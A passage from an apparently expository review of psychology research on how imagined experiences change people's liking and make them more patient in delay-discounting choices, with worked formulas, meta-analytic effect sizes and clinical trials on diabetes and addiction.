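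In the first study, liking also rose for the places paired with disliked people (d = 0.71), though it should have fallen if a place simply took on the value of the person. Benoit and colleagues point out that people often come to like things after repeated exposure, and that the study had no places paired with neutral people to measure this effect. Imagining an unpleasant meeting might therefore have made the rise smaller than it would otherwise have been. The comparison between liked and disliked people still holds, because the volunteers imagined both kinds of meeting equally often.

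This is better evidence of storage than a choice made while imagining, since the volunteers rated each place later and on its own. But a volunteer who saw the name of the bus stop could have remembered the imagined meeting and rated the stop accordingly. Benoit and colleagues reply that brain activity during the imagining predicted how much liking for the place would rise. That makes it more likely that the change began then, though a more absorbing scene would also be easier to remember. The ratings came soon after the scan, so they don't show how long the effect lasts.

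### Learning about Sally

Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, looked for the rule by which people learn from imagined experiences. Each volunteer named 90 acquaintances, and the researchers picked six the volunteer felt roughly neutral about. Two became "high-reward" people, two became "low-reward" people, and the last two stayed out of the task as a baseline. Fifty volunteers took part, but one fell asleep in the scanner, leaving 49.

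On each of 96 trials, the volunteer saw the names of one high-reward and one low-reward person, say Sally and Harry, and chose the one who seemed more likely to bring a pleasant episode. A sentence then described a scene with the chosen person. The scene was pleasant on 80 per cent of trials for high-reward people and 30 per cent for low-reward people, and otherwise neutral or unpleasant. For example, Sally might wish the volunteer a happy birthday, or return a borrowed bike broken. The volunteer imagined the scene for 8 seconds and rated how pleasant it was.

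Dabas and colleagues treated that rating as the reward in this rule:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the value of the chosen person and r is the pleasantness of the imagined scene. This is the earlier update without γ, because each scene ends there, with no later state whose value could count. Suppose Sally starts at Q = 0.5, the volunteer imagines a scene worth r = 0.9, and α is 0.3. The error is 0.4, and Sally rises to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. A second scene just as pleasant raises her by less, to about 0.70, because the volunteer now expects more of her. (In fitting the rule, the researchers reduced each rating to 0 or 1.)

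The model turns these values into choices with a second formula:

P(Sally) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(Sally) − Q(Harry)]))

P(Sally) is the probability of choosing Sally, and β sets how strongly the choice depends on value. If β is 5 and the values are 0.62 for Sally and 0.5 for Harry, the probability of choosing Sally is 65 per cent.

Volunteers came to choose the high-reward people much more often than chance. Of the five models the researchers compared, this rule best fitted the choices of 32 volunteers. A model in which people tend to repeat their earlier choices, without learning from reward, best fitted another 11, and a mixture of the two best fitted the remaining 6.

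After the task, the volunteers liked the high-reward people more than before, compared with the baseline people. Their liking for the low-reward people didn't change. Volunteers who had chosen the high-reward people more consistently also tended to show a larger rise in liking (a correlation of 0.40). The volunteers knew that Sally hadn't wished them a happy birthday in the scanner, so at least some of the value remained even though they knew its source was made up.

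Activity in the lower part of the striatum rose and fell with the prediction errors the rule calculated. When the errors were larger, this area was also more closely coupled with a part of the prefrontal cortex. Activity in that part differed from one imagined person to another and reflected each person's current value. So an imagined scene seems to engage some of the same brain processes as a real reward. A scanner measures blood flow, not dopamine, and can't show that the striatum caused the change in liking.

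### Imagining or just reading

The evidence that imagining caused the learning is weaker because the experimenters wrote the scenes. A volunteer could have learned which names came with nice sentences without imagining anything, just as she could learn which of two slot machines pays out more often. The instructions also told her to choose the person who would bring a pleasant episode. The prediction errors could likewise reflect surprise at the sentence. Liking is the more convincing measure because the question was about the real Sally, but people can also warm to someone after reading nice things about her.

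Dabas and colleagues estimated how vividly the volunteers imagined each scene, using a pattern of brain activity that earlier research had linked to the vividness of imagined future events. The pattern suggested that the volunteers imagined scenes vividly in both conditions, and more vividly with the high-reward people (d = 0.46). Among scenes with those people, the more vivid ones were also rated as more strongly pleasant or unpleasant. A response lasting the full 8 seconds of imagining fitted the striatal signal better than a brief response to the sentence did.

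This makes it hard to believe that the volunteers were only reading. But the imagining may not have been necessary, since a happier sentence could produce both a more vivid picture and more liking. To test this, a second group could read the same sentences about their own acquaintances while doing something that makes imagining difficult, such as counting the vowels. The sentences would be enough if this group's liking rose just as much, but imagining would be a much better explanation if it barely rose.

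A person deciding on a career also makes up the scenes she imagines. In Dabas and colleagues' task, somebody else had chosen Sally's sentence, so it could surprise the volunteer. A daydreamer who always makes Sally kind will soon expect kindness from her, and the prediction error will shrink to zero. The daydreamer can still surprise herself when a scene develops in a way she didn't foresee, or when she imagines it in detail and it feels different from what she expected. The experiment offers little evidence about how often that happens.

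### Fear from a picture in the mind

Neither experiment made people like something less. Dabas and colleagues suggest that the low-reward scenes were less vivid and not unpleasant enough, and that repeated encounters may have increased liking at the same time. Research on fear suggests that imagined events can also lower value. Dabas and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mueller and colleagues, which found evidence that unpleasant mental imagery can create a new conditioned fear. Nothing harmful happened in that study, so the unpleasantness had to come from people's reactions to what they imagined.

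Imagination may also reduce fear. Reddan and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who had learned to fear a sound responded to it less fearfully after imagining it without the shock that used to follow. The same rule can describe this. If the sound has a value of −1 and nothing bad follows it in imagination, then r is 0, the prediction error is 1, and with α = 0.3 the value rises to −0.7. This requires the person to imagine the sound without also imagining the shock, which may be difficult for an anxious person.

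### If imagining only moves value around

Benoit and colleagues describe their main result as a transfer of value from a liked person to a neutral place. One could object that this process is circular. If the score for an imagined event comes from values the person already has, imagining the event can't tell her anything new about what is good. On this view, imagining a friend at a bus stop only transfers some of her affection for the friend to the bus stop, which is no better than it was before.

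Moving value can still be useful when it ends up somewhere it will affect a choice, as it did for the agent at the glass door. The student may know that she likes calming frightened animals and that rural vets do a lot of it, but may never have put the two together while choosing her courses. The connection has to be real, so moving affection from a friend to a bus stop helps only if the friend is likely to be there.

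The objection also assumes that the score of a scene is just the sum of the scores of its parts, which isn't true of onion mints. Someone who knows how flavours interact can reach a judgement that she hadn't stored for either onions or mints, and it could stop her from buying them. Her judgement still rests on past experience, but it didn't exist as a value before she imagined the taste.

The salt-starved rats are a stronger exception. They had learned a strongly negative value for salt, and the favourable score came from their body's new need for it. If Byrnes's explanation is right, the score for an expected outcome can draw on innate knowledge about salt that the rat has had no chance to learn from experience. Imagining could then correct a learned value without any new experience of the outcome. But such innate knowledge covers few outcomes. An innate response to salt was probably useful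 to rats, but people are unlikely to have evolved one to accountancy, so someone imagining an accountant's office could respond innately only to something in the scene, such as loneliness or a friendly face.

The objection is strongest when someone keeps imagining the same scene. If she scores the scene at 0.9 each time and α is 0.3, a stored value of 0.5 rises to about 0.89 after ten repetitions. She may have learned something from the first repetition, but the other nine only moved her stored value closer to her first guess. Ten real weeks in a veterinary practice would each be different, and some would probably be bad.

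## What imagining the future does to delay discounting

To have the career she imagines as a vet, the student will have to give things up, perhaps a paid summer job for an unpaid placement on a farm. How much she gives up depends partly on how much less she values a reward the longer she has to wait for it. Psychologists call this drop in value *delay discounting* and usually measure it by offering people a smaller sum of money now or a larger one later. Since 2010, many experiments have found that people wait for the larger sum more often after *episodic future thinking*, which means imagining a specific event in their own future in detail.

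### From choices to a discount rate

Chen, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, give the usual formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what the delayed reward is worth now, A is its amount, and D is the delay. The *discount rate*, k, sets how steeply V falls as the delay grows. Suppose someone offers the student 100 dollars in 180 days. If her k is 0.01 per day, the offer is worth 100 / (1 + 1.8) ≈ 36 dollars to her now, so she would take 40 dollars today instead. If imagining the future halves her k to 0.005, the same offer is worth 100 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53 dollars, so she would turn down the 40 dollars.

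Researchers estimate k from a person's choices. They might first offer her 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in 180 days, then lower the immediate sum whenever she takes it and raise it whenever she waits, until they find the sum at which she switches. If she switches at 36 dollars, her k is about 0.01. They repeat this for several delays and fit one curve to the results. Some researchers plot the switching points against the delays and measure the area under the line instead of using the formula. The area is larger for a more patient person.

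This curve differs in shape from the one the discount factor γ produces in a learning algorithm. With γ, each day of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value, so if 100 dollars falls to 50 after 100 days, it falls to 25 after 200. With k = 0.01, it also falls to 50 after 100 days, but only to 33 after 200. A person who discounts this way can change her mind just because time has passed. At k = 0.01, the student prefers 40 dollars now to 100 in 180 days. If both offers are moved a year later, they are worth about 9 and 16 dollars to her today, so she plans to wait for the 100, but when the year is up she takes the 40.

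### Cues, choices and control tasks

A typical experiment runs like this:

1. The participant lists events she is looking forward to at several points in the future, such as next week, next month and in six months.
2. She describes each one in detail. Virginia Tech's *Researchers aim to improve diabetes management in rural and urban communities* (2021) gives a family gathering, a holiday and the birth of a grandchild as examples, and people have to picture who will be there, what they will be doing and how they will feel.
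3. She or the researcher turns each description into a short cue, such as "Ana's wedding".
4. Before an offer, the cue appears on a screen with a delay, and she imagines the event. In a version that Chen and colleagues describe, she has 15 seconds for this and can't move on during the first three.
5. She chooses between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, with no time limit.
6. After many such choices, the researcher calculates her discounting and compares it with discounting in a control condition.

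If control participants see no cue, a difference in discounting might come from seeing something pleasant and personal on the screen rather than from imagining the future. Many researchers therefore ask control participants to recall recent events in equal detail. Others ask them to think about the future without picturing an event, for instance by estimating what the later sum would buy.

Researchers usually match the imagined event to the delay of the money. This would be awkward in everyday life, where temptations don't come with a specific delay to match. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, tested 160 people and found that imagining future events reduced discounting compared with recalling recent ones. They found no difference between matched and unmatched events.

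### The experiments that started it

In 2010 Jan Peters and Christian Büchel reported the effect in *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*. They scanned volunteers' brains while the volunteers chose between sums of money. Some offers came with a reminder of an event from the volunteer's own life, and control offers did not. According to *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices*, the volunteer had planned each event for about the time of the payment. People chose the later money more often when they saw a reminder, and those who reported more imagery changed their choices more. The task did not require them to imagine the events, so the link with imagery is some evidence that the imagery, rather than the words alone, affected their choices.

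Benoit, Gilbert and Burgess made a more closely controlled comparison in 2011. They gave volunteers a sum, a delay and a setting, such as a pub, and asked them either to imagine spending the money there or to estimate what it would buy. The volunteers then chose between a sooner and a later sum. They were more patient after imagining than after estimating, although both tasks had them think about the same money at the same future date. The sample was small, as in much of the early work.

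The effect occurs in adolescents as well as adults. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) reports it in 44 people aged 13 to 16 (d = 0.44). If the changes follow a bell curve, about two in three became more patient.

### How large the effect is

In *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking*, Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from 48 articles and found an average effect of g = 0.44 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). Benoit had also run the 2011 experiment, so the review was not independent, but the team published its data and analysis.

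Here g is the difference between the average scores with and without imagining, divided by how much scores vary between people, with a slight correction for small samples. If patience follows a bell curve, a g of 0.44 means that the average person who imagines the future is more patient than about 67 per cent of people in the control condition. A randomly chosen person who imagined the future would be more patient than a randomly chosen person from the control condition about 62 per cent of the time. The effect is modest but useful, and many people in the control condition are still more patient than many of those who imagined the future.

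Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis of 47 studies found a slightly larger average effect of g = 0.52. A thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, *The effect of episodic future thinking on delay discounting*, pooled 40 studies and also found a medium-sized effect. The three analyses must share many experiments, so their agreement mainly shows that the average doesn't depend on one team's methods. A flaw common to the experiments could still bias all three averages.

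The most likely problem is that researchers did not publish experiments that found no effect. Small experiments give noisy results, which should scatter evenly above and below the true effect. If the low results are missing, they may have gone unpublished. Rösch and colleagues checked for this in several ways, with conflicting results. One standard test found lopsided scatter, while two others found no sign of bias. Another method, which estimates the results that seem to be missing and fills them in, added 13 studies and lowered the average effect size to 0.30. The team had also tracked down unpublished experiments, which supplied 16 per cent of the effect sizes. These averaged 0.31, which was not significantly different from zero or from the published average of 0.46.

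A g of about 0.3 is probably the safer estimate. At that size, the average person who imagines the future would still be more patient than about 62 per cent of the controls. Rösch and colleagues knew of no large preregistered replication, which would establish the size of the effect better than another meta-analysis.

### What makes it stronger or weaker

The effect varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, and Rösch and colleagues compared groups of experiments to find out why.

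| Type of experiment | Average g |
| --- | --- |
| People imagined pleasant events | 0.52 |
| People imagined neutral events | 0.18 (not significant) |
| People imagined unpleasant events | −0.18 (not significant) |
| The imagined event involved the later reward or its consequences | 0.71 |
| The imagined event was about something else | 0.39 |
| Participants from groups prone to impulsive choices, such as smokers | 0.60 |
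| Other participants | 0.37 |
| Different people in the two conditions | 0.51 |
| The same people in both conditions | 0.32 |

The effect remained when the control tasks were stricter. g was 0.55 in comparison with people who thought about the future without picturing an event, and 0.43 in comparison with people who pictured the past or the present. A single experiment in the Wellington thesis led to the same conclusion, since neither recalling the past nor estimating what the later sum would buy affected discounting. In another of its experiments, imagining future events affected discounting only when the events were personally relevant.

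Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, tested whether recalling events also reduces discounting, because recalling an event and imagining one may use similar mental processes. In their first experiment, recalling events reduced discounting when they measured the area under the curve, but not when they fitted k. In the second, it had no significant effect compared with counting, and in the third it had no effect compared with any of the control tasks. Any effect of recalling events is weaker and less reliable than the effect of imagining future ones. The choice of measure also matters for the rest of the literature, since the Wellington thesis found that studies using k report smaller effects than studies using the area.

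Vividness seems to help too. In the experiments that measured it, an extra standard deviation of vividness was associated with an increase of 0.18 in g. However, only about a third of the articles had the necessary ratings, and experiments with vivid cues may differ from others in many ways. In *What's in a cue*, Downey, Xu and colleagues (2025) used software to analyse what participants with overweight or obesity had written about their futures. Such descriptions can vary in both vividness and subject, such as health, family or celebrations, so vivid descriptions may also be about different things from dull ones.

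The clearest result in the table may be that imagining an event has more effect when the event is connected to the later reward. When Rösch and colleagues put the significant factors into one model, leaving out vividness because too few studies had measured it, only this connection still made a clear difference. Even so, picturing an unrelated event, such as Ana's wedding, makes people wait somewhat longer for money, and it isn't obvious why. Kinley (2024) doubts the most natural explanation, that the person has simulated the reward and felt what it is worth.

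### Imagining something bad

In *The Value of Emotion*, a set of three experiments from 2013, people chose the later money more often when they imagined positive future events than when they imagined nothing, and the immediate money more often when they imagined negative ones. Neutral events made no difference. This suggests that imagining doesn't work only by drawing attention to the future, because unpleasant events should then make people patient too. Ye and colleagues' averages are consistent with these results, at 0.64 for positive events and −0.03 for neutral or negative ones.

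The evidence that imagining bad futures makes people *less* patient is weaker. Rösch and colleagues' average of −0.18 comes from very few experiments, and its uncertainty is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. They describe the results of direct comparisons between pleasant and unpleasant events as mixed. In one of these comparisons, *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking*, Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues (2019) attached negative, neutral and positive personal events to the offers and concluded that how concrete an event is and how it feels affect these decisions independently. Chen and colleagues also list an experiment with drinkers in which discounting fell after people imagined either negative or positive events.

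The effects of imagining a bad future matter in practice because health campaigns rely on them. *Episodic Future Thinking about Smoking-Related Illness* (2022) asked smokers to imagine an illness caused by their smoking, and measured their discounting, craving and demand for cigarettes. In a review of similar experiments, Chen and colleagues report that scenes about harm or health goals reduced demand for the substance more than general scenes did. But these scenes did not reduce discounting, and in one experiment they increased it.

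That pattern makes sense if an imagined scene mainly changes the value of what is in it. A smoker who pictures herself in a hospital bed may want a cigarette less without becoming more willing to wait for money. She may even see less reason to save for a future she has just imagined as short and miserable.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Someone who has just pictured a wedding in June, and must then choose between 40 dollars now and 100 dollars in June, can probably guess that the researcher hopes she will wait. If the money is hypothetical, she loses nothing by doing so. Psychologists call such hints *demand characteristics*, and it is reasonable to worry that they influence people's choices. Stein and colleagues found in 2018 that smokers who imagined the future were more likely than the control group to work out the experiment's purpose, but adjusting for this did not change the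 result.

Rung and Madden (2019), in *Demand characteristics in episodic future thinking II*, tested the objection. Their control condition gave participants an even stronger hint about how to behave, but used cues that in theory should not affect discounting. If participants were only being helpful, those cues should have reduced discounting at least as much as imagined futures did, but only the theoretically relevant cues reduced it.

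Brown, Bickel and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic future thinking in type 2 diabetes*, took a similar approach with a control task for clinical trials. One control group made cues from information about managing diabetes, which takes about as much effort as imagining events and gives people a similar reason to expect improvement. Another control group had no cues. People who imagined their futures showed lower discounting than either control group. The two control groups did not differ, so expecting to improve doesn't seem to be enough to lower discounting.

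The meta-analytic evidence that participants aren't just trying to please the experimenters is weaker. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants in each experiment could have guessed its purpose. The average effect was 0.53 where guessing was least likely, 0.20 where it was moderately likely and 0.38 where it was most likely. If guessing produced the effect, it should have been largest where guessing was most likely. But the researchers made these ratings without asking the participants, and the three groups of experiments may differ in other ways. Rung and Madden's experiment and the health-information control are better reasons to think that people really become more patient. Neither rules out that wanting to please contributes to the effect, especially where the outcome is a questionnaire about cravings.

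### Whether patience outlasts the cue

In most of these experiments, people imagine an event and choose seconds later, so simulation during the decision could explain the result. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers have to remove the cues and measure discounting again. Rung and Madden concluded from their experiments that the effect may not extend well to choices without cues.

*Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss* (2022) is the best long-term test. All the participants had prediabetes and joined a six-month weight-loss programme, and some also trained in imagining future events. Their discounting fell more than the control group's, both when they were cued to imagine future events (p = 0.0035) and when they weren't (p = 0.048).

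The uncued result is more interesting if you think imagining trains stored value, but it only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Practice could also explain it. After six months, people know their imagined events by heart and can recall one without a cue. A participant who thought of her grandchild during the uncued task would seem to have become permanently more patient, when she had only learned to prompt herself. That could be just as useful to her, provided she remembers to do it when she is tempted.

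### Weight and blood sugar

People with diabetes face a choice like the one between 40 dollars now and 100 later. CenterWatch's *Episodic Future Thinking to Improve Management of Type 2 Diabetes*, which describes a 24-week trial, notes that changes in diet and exercise often bring little or no short-term benefit and may be unpleasant. If steep discounting is part of the problem, making people more patient should improve their health.

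So far, imagining the future has mostly not improved people's health. In the six-month prediabetes trial, participants' weight, physical activity and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months) all improved, and 68 per cent of participants ended below the prediabetes range. But those who had practised imagining did no better on any of these measures than those who hadn't. The weight-loss programme may have worked so well that it left little for imagining to add, or the extra patience about money may not have changed what people ate.

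*Episodic Future Thinking in a Fully Remote, Multi-Component Behavioral Intervention* reports a 24-week randomized trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Everyone received education, coaching and an app for tracking their health. In addition, 46 people imagined future events and 44 did a control task. Discounting fell more in the group that imagined the future, but the exercise had no overall effect on HbA1c or weight. People did the exercise less and less as the trial went on, which may have limited its effect.

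This pilot trial had about 45 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit. HbA1c did fall more with imagining among people who had discounted steeply at the start. That is plausible, and it fits the larger effects that Rösch and colleagues found in impulsive groups. But differences between subgroups in a sample of 90 often disappear in the next trial, and the researchers treat this one as a reason to run larger trials aimed at steep discounters.

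Shorter experiments on eating have mixed results. Rösch and colleagues cite one study in which people who imagined their futures took in fewer calories in a food court, and another that found weight loss. In *Bleak present bright future II*, adults at risk of diabetes discounted less when they imagined the future, but their demand for fast food did not change significantly. Some participants in the same experiment read a short story about economic scarcity, which made them discount more. Someone who has just lost her income may be right to discount more and take the 40 dollars. Rösch and colleagues point out that a smaller, certain reward can be better than a larger one that may never arrive.

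Losing weight also takes more than the single button press that secures a larger, later sum in the money task. A dieter has to make the patient choice several times a day for months, often without being prompted to imagine anything. Rösch and colleagues cite research suggesting that merely fantasizing about a good outcome can make people less likely to work for it, and that lasting change may require them to identify the obstacles as well.

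### Smoking and drinking

Results for addictive substances look better. Chen and colleagues list 21 comparisons involving users of cigarettes, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine, and imagining the future reduced discounting in 17 of them. Demand for the substance or actual use fell in 15 of the 18 comparisons that also measured either one. Craving fell less reliably, in two of the four comparisons that measured it.

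A count like this gives a study of 18 people the same weight as a study of 200. The largest study in the list, with 210 smokers, found no significant change in discounting or demand. Many of the others measured demand by asking people how much they would buy at various prices, without selling them anything. Such answers are easy to change and don't commit a smoker to smoking less.

Discounting and demand also change together less consistently than the theory behind these treatments suggests. In three studies, of 29 smokers, 90 cannabis users and 45 drinkers, demand or use fell without a significant change in discounting. In another experiment with drinkers, discounting fell but demand didn't. Chen and colleagues warn that few studies have checked whether discounting changes first and substance use follows. Imagining the future might therefore reduce drinking in some way other than by making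 people more patient, for instance by reminding them of a reason to be sober on Saturday.

Athamneh and colleagues ran the most realistic of the alcohol studies. People with alcohol use disorder first recorded their normal drinking each day. They then came to the laboratory and described future events, and for the next 14 days they received two text messages a day reminding them to imagine those events. Their daily drinking fell. They gave daily breath samples as well as reporting their drinking, so the fall is harder to explain as participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The measurements stopped while the messages were still arriving, so the study doesn't show how much these people drank after the messages ended.

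## Why imagining the future makes people more patient

The most common explanation is that someone who imagines a later reward feels some of its value now. Suppose the student is again offered 40 dollars today or 100 dollars in six months, and would normally take the 40. If she first pictures the weekend by the sea that the 100 dollars would pay for, she may enjoy the thought almost as much as if she were leaving tomorrow. The 100 dollars then seems closer to its full value, so she waits.

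This is decision-time simulation applied to money. On that basis, Kinley (2024) predicts in *Time in Mind* that the more successfully people simulate the future, the more patient they should become.

Brain scans offer some support. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* describes a 2011 study by Mitchell and colleagues in which people imagined enjoyable events happening now or in the future. Activity in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex was weaker when they imagined future events. People with a smaller drop in activity more often chose delayed money in a test a week later. Delay may therefore weaken the feeling that a simulation produces. But people who already cared more about the future might also have imagined it with more feeling.

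### Cues that have nothing to do with the money

Imagining events unrelated to the money, such as Ana's wedding, also makes people somewhat more patient, even though picturing the wedding gives no preview of what the 100 dollars will buy. This is hard to explain if the student has to feel the reward in advance, because she would then have to imagine the reward itself. O'Donnell and colleagues found that the event doesn't even have to fall at the same time as the payment.

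Mok (2017) gave young adults choices about delayed money and choices about uncertain money, with and without personal cues. The cues made people more willing to wait but did not change how they valued uncertain rewards. If the cues worked by prompting pleasant thoughts that made any larger sum more tempting, they should have affected both kinds of choice.

Imagining could also work by drawing attention away from what is immediately available. In *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* (2019), people became more patient after imagining events in the future, in the past, or elsewhere in the present. The past events could not have been previews of a later reward. But shifting attention can't be the whole explanation, because Duff and colleagues found that recalling past events did not reliably make people more patient, and imagining the future usually works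 better than recalling the past.

### People who cannot picture the future

Damage to the hippocampus can leave people unable to remember their past or picture a future event in detail. In 2012 and 2013, Kwan and colleagues found that people with this kind of amnesia discounted delayed rewards no more steeply than healthy people. If patience depended on previewing rewards, they should have discounted much more steeply.

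That is weaker evidence against the simulated-reward account than it seems. Healthy people may not picture anything either when they choose between two sums without a cue, in which case losing the ability to imagine the future would make no difference. Cues provide a better test, but two studies from 2015 had different results. Kwan and colleagues found that cues about personal future events could make even people with amnesia more patient. Palombo and colleagues asked people to imagine spending the later reward. This reduced discounting in healthy people but not in people with amnesia, according to *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice*.

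The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A woman who can't picture her niece's graduation may still know that it is in June and that she wants to be there, and a cue can remind her of this. But she has no such facts about how she would spend an unexpected 100 dollars, so she would have to imagine it. If so, thinking about a future event can make people more patient either by reminding them of what they already know about it, without imagining it in detail, or by leading them to construct a detailed scene. But people with such severe amnesia are rare, and the results could also differ because the patients were different.

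*The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* suggests another possibility, that people can simulate the feeling of receiving a reward without constructing the event around it. This fits a finding that damage to the lower medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to take part in valuing rewards, does make people more impatient. But the simulated-reward account is harder to test, because a patient who can't describe any scene might still be simulating the feeling.

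Evidence from more common conditions seems more favorable to the simulated-reward account. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covered research on Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. According to an editorial, *Exploring future thinking processes in intertemporal choice and delay discounting*, difficulty imagining the future consistently occurred alongside changes in discounting in all three. But these conditions affect much more than imagination. A depressed person may have trouble picturing next summer and also expect little pleasure from it, and either could make her take the money now.

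### Knowing that you have a future

Kinley tested whether better simulation makes people more patient. In his first study, students described future events, rated what it was like to imagine them, and then saw cues about them while choosing between sums of money. None of the ratings, including those for vividness and emotion, predicted how much the cues changed a student's choices. But all the students might have imagined their events well enough, leaving too little variation to detect a link.

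He therefore had one group describe something that might happen to them in about 90 days, such as moving into a new flat, and the other describe a public event that did not concern them in particular, such as an election. Each student then made a series of choices between money now and money after one of five delays. The title of the event appeared only beside rewards due in 90 days. Kinley used the student's choices at the other four delays to predict how patient the student would have been at 90 days without the title, and compared that with what the student actually chose.

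He ran this experiment twice, with 146 and 222 students after exclusions. In the first run, the personal events had a larger effect than the public ones only after he removed 16 extreme results. He suspected that five choices per delay gave too rough a measurement, so he used 25 in the second run. This time the difference appeared before he removed any extreme results (p = 0.047) and was clearer after he removed them (p = 0.001).

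Students in the personal group also imagined their events more successfully. In the second run, they rated the feeling of living through the event in advance at an average of 68 out of 100, compared with 58 in the other group, and vividness at 82, compared with 70. But these differences did not explain the difference in patience. The correlation between a student's feeling of living through the event and the effect of the cue was −0.07 in the first run and −0.02 in the second.

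Kinley suggests that the event mattered mainly because it belonged to the student's own life. Thinking about moving into a flat may bring to mind a person's goals and the general direction of her life. She can know these things without picturing them, which would explain why cues sometimes work in people with amnesia. Kinley also cites Burns and colleagues, who found in 2022 that imagining events in other people's futures did not reduce discounting. *Back to the future* (2023) reports that recalling self-defining memories amplifies the effect of imagining the future, as one would expect if a sense of one's own life story matters.

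Kinley also argues that some rewards are hard to preview. When he imagines his graduation, the scene stands for becoming an educated person, which interests him more than the feel of the gown. Similarly, the student may picture herself in a vet's overalls, which remind her of something she wants to be even if she doesn't find them attractive. Kinley thinks imagining can work both by simulating concrete rewards and by symbolizing abstract ones.

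Kinley's experiments leave plenty of room for doubt. The students rated their imagining when they described the event, not when they saw the cue and chose. Those in the personal group also wrote much longer descriptions (an average of 57 words against 34 in the second run), so they may have been more involved in the task. Kinley did not measure how important the events were to the students, and he calls his explanation speculation. He accepts that vividness might matter when people imagine the reward itself, which his students did not do. The results are good evidence that vividness isn't always why cues work, but they don't show that it never matters.

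### A patient person with a noisy view

In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) argue that someone who could not reliably judge the value of distant events would look impatient even if she cared about next year exactly as much as today.

Suppose a reward t months away will really be worth u to her. She simulates it and gets a signal, s:

s = u + noise

The noise is zero on average, so her simulation is as likely to overestimate the reward as to underestimate it. The variance of the noise, a measure of its spread, grows in proportion to the delay. If the variance is σ² for a reward one month away, it is σ²t for one t months away.

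She also has a *prior*, a belief about what rewards of this kind are usually worth before she simulates this one. Suppose her prior is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of τ². To make the best estimate, she averages the simulation and the prior, weighting each by how reliable it is, which means by 1 divided by its variance:

estimate = [s/(σ²t) + 0/τ²] / [1/(σ²t) + 1/τ²]

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ²t gives

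estimate = s / (1 + αt), where α = σ²/τ²

Over many simulations, s averages out to u. Her average estimate is therefore the true value multiplied by

D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

This has the same form as the usual formula for delay discounting, with α in place of k. A researcher who looked only at her choices would conclude that she discounted the future, although she doesn't care any less about later rewards.

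If α is 0.1 per month, a reward a year away gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 1.2) ≈ 0.45. A reward that will be worth 100 to her therefore seems worth 45 on average. If she imagines it clearly enough to halve the variance of the noise, α falls to 0.05 and the weight rises to 1 / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.63. The same reward now seems worth 63 on average, so she will turn down smaller immediate rewards that she would have taken before.

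The exact shape of the curve depends on the variance of the noise growing steadily, but Gabaix and Laibson show that her apparent discount rate still falls with delay if that growth slows. The rate would be constant, as γ makes it in a learning algorithm, only if the variance grew exponentially, which they consider implausible.

The effect of distance also depends on the prior. Gabaix and Laibson defend a prior with an average of zero partly because good and bad events are both common, and partly because even a pleasant event takes time that could be spent on something else. With a different prior, distance can make an event look better. Suppose holidays are usually worth 1 to someone, but next year's will be worth only 0.5. A year ahead, with α = 0.1, her average estimate will be 1 − 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ 0.77, and the holiday will seem less attractive as it gets closer.

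### Impatience or a poor view

Some evidence fits the idea that impatience can come from poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson cite experiments in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when the task resembled foraging. The monkeys are unlikely to have cared about the next few seconds in only one of the tasks. In another experiment, people who had an extra hour to think about how to divide up some work made more patient choices. Thinking longer could have improved their estimate of the future, but the delay could also have let a temptation pass.

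The noise account also explains why the student might plan to wait for the 100 dollars and then take the 40 once it is available. By then she can judge the 40 accurately, while the 100 is still hard to judge. She would have no reason to pay to lock in her earlier choice, because she would expect her later judgement to be better informed, whereas someone who expected to give in to temptation might pay. Gabaix and Laibson point out that people in experiments are usually unwilling to pay much for such restrictions. This doesn't prove that noise is responsible, since people who fail to foresee their own impatience wouldn't pay either.

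The noise account fits the imagining experiments less well. Gabaix and Laibson cite Peters and Büchel's result as support, arguing that the cues made future periods easier to imagine. But knowing more about Ana's wedding doesn't obviously help anyone judge what 100 dollars will be worth in June. The noise account therefore has nearly as much trouble as the simulated-reward account explaining why imagining events unrelated to the reward makes people more patient.

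### Thinking harder about larger sums

People are usually more patient with large rewards than with small ones, a pattern that psychologists call the *magnitude effect*. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, explain this by letting the person reduce the noise through mental effort. Because effort is costly, she makes more of it when more is at stake. In their model, the discount rate is

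k = 1 / (βr)

where r is the size of the reward and β is how strongly her effort responds to it. Suppose β is 1, with money in dollars and time in days. For a reward of 100 dollars, k is 0.01, so over 180 days the reward keeps 36 per cent of its value. For 1,000 dollars, k is 0.001, and the reward keeps 85 per cent.

The formula alone isn't much of an achievement, because Gershman and Bhui assume that the amount of information in a simulation rises with the reward in just the way needed to produce the formula. Their more distinctive prediction is that if people simulate large rewards with less noise, their choices between large rewards should be more consistent as well as more patient.

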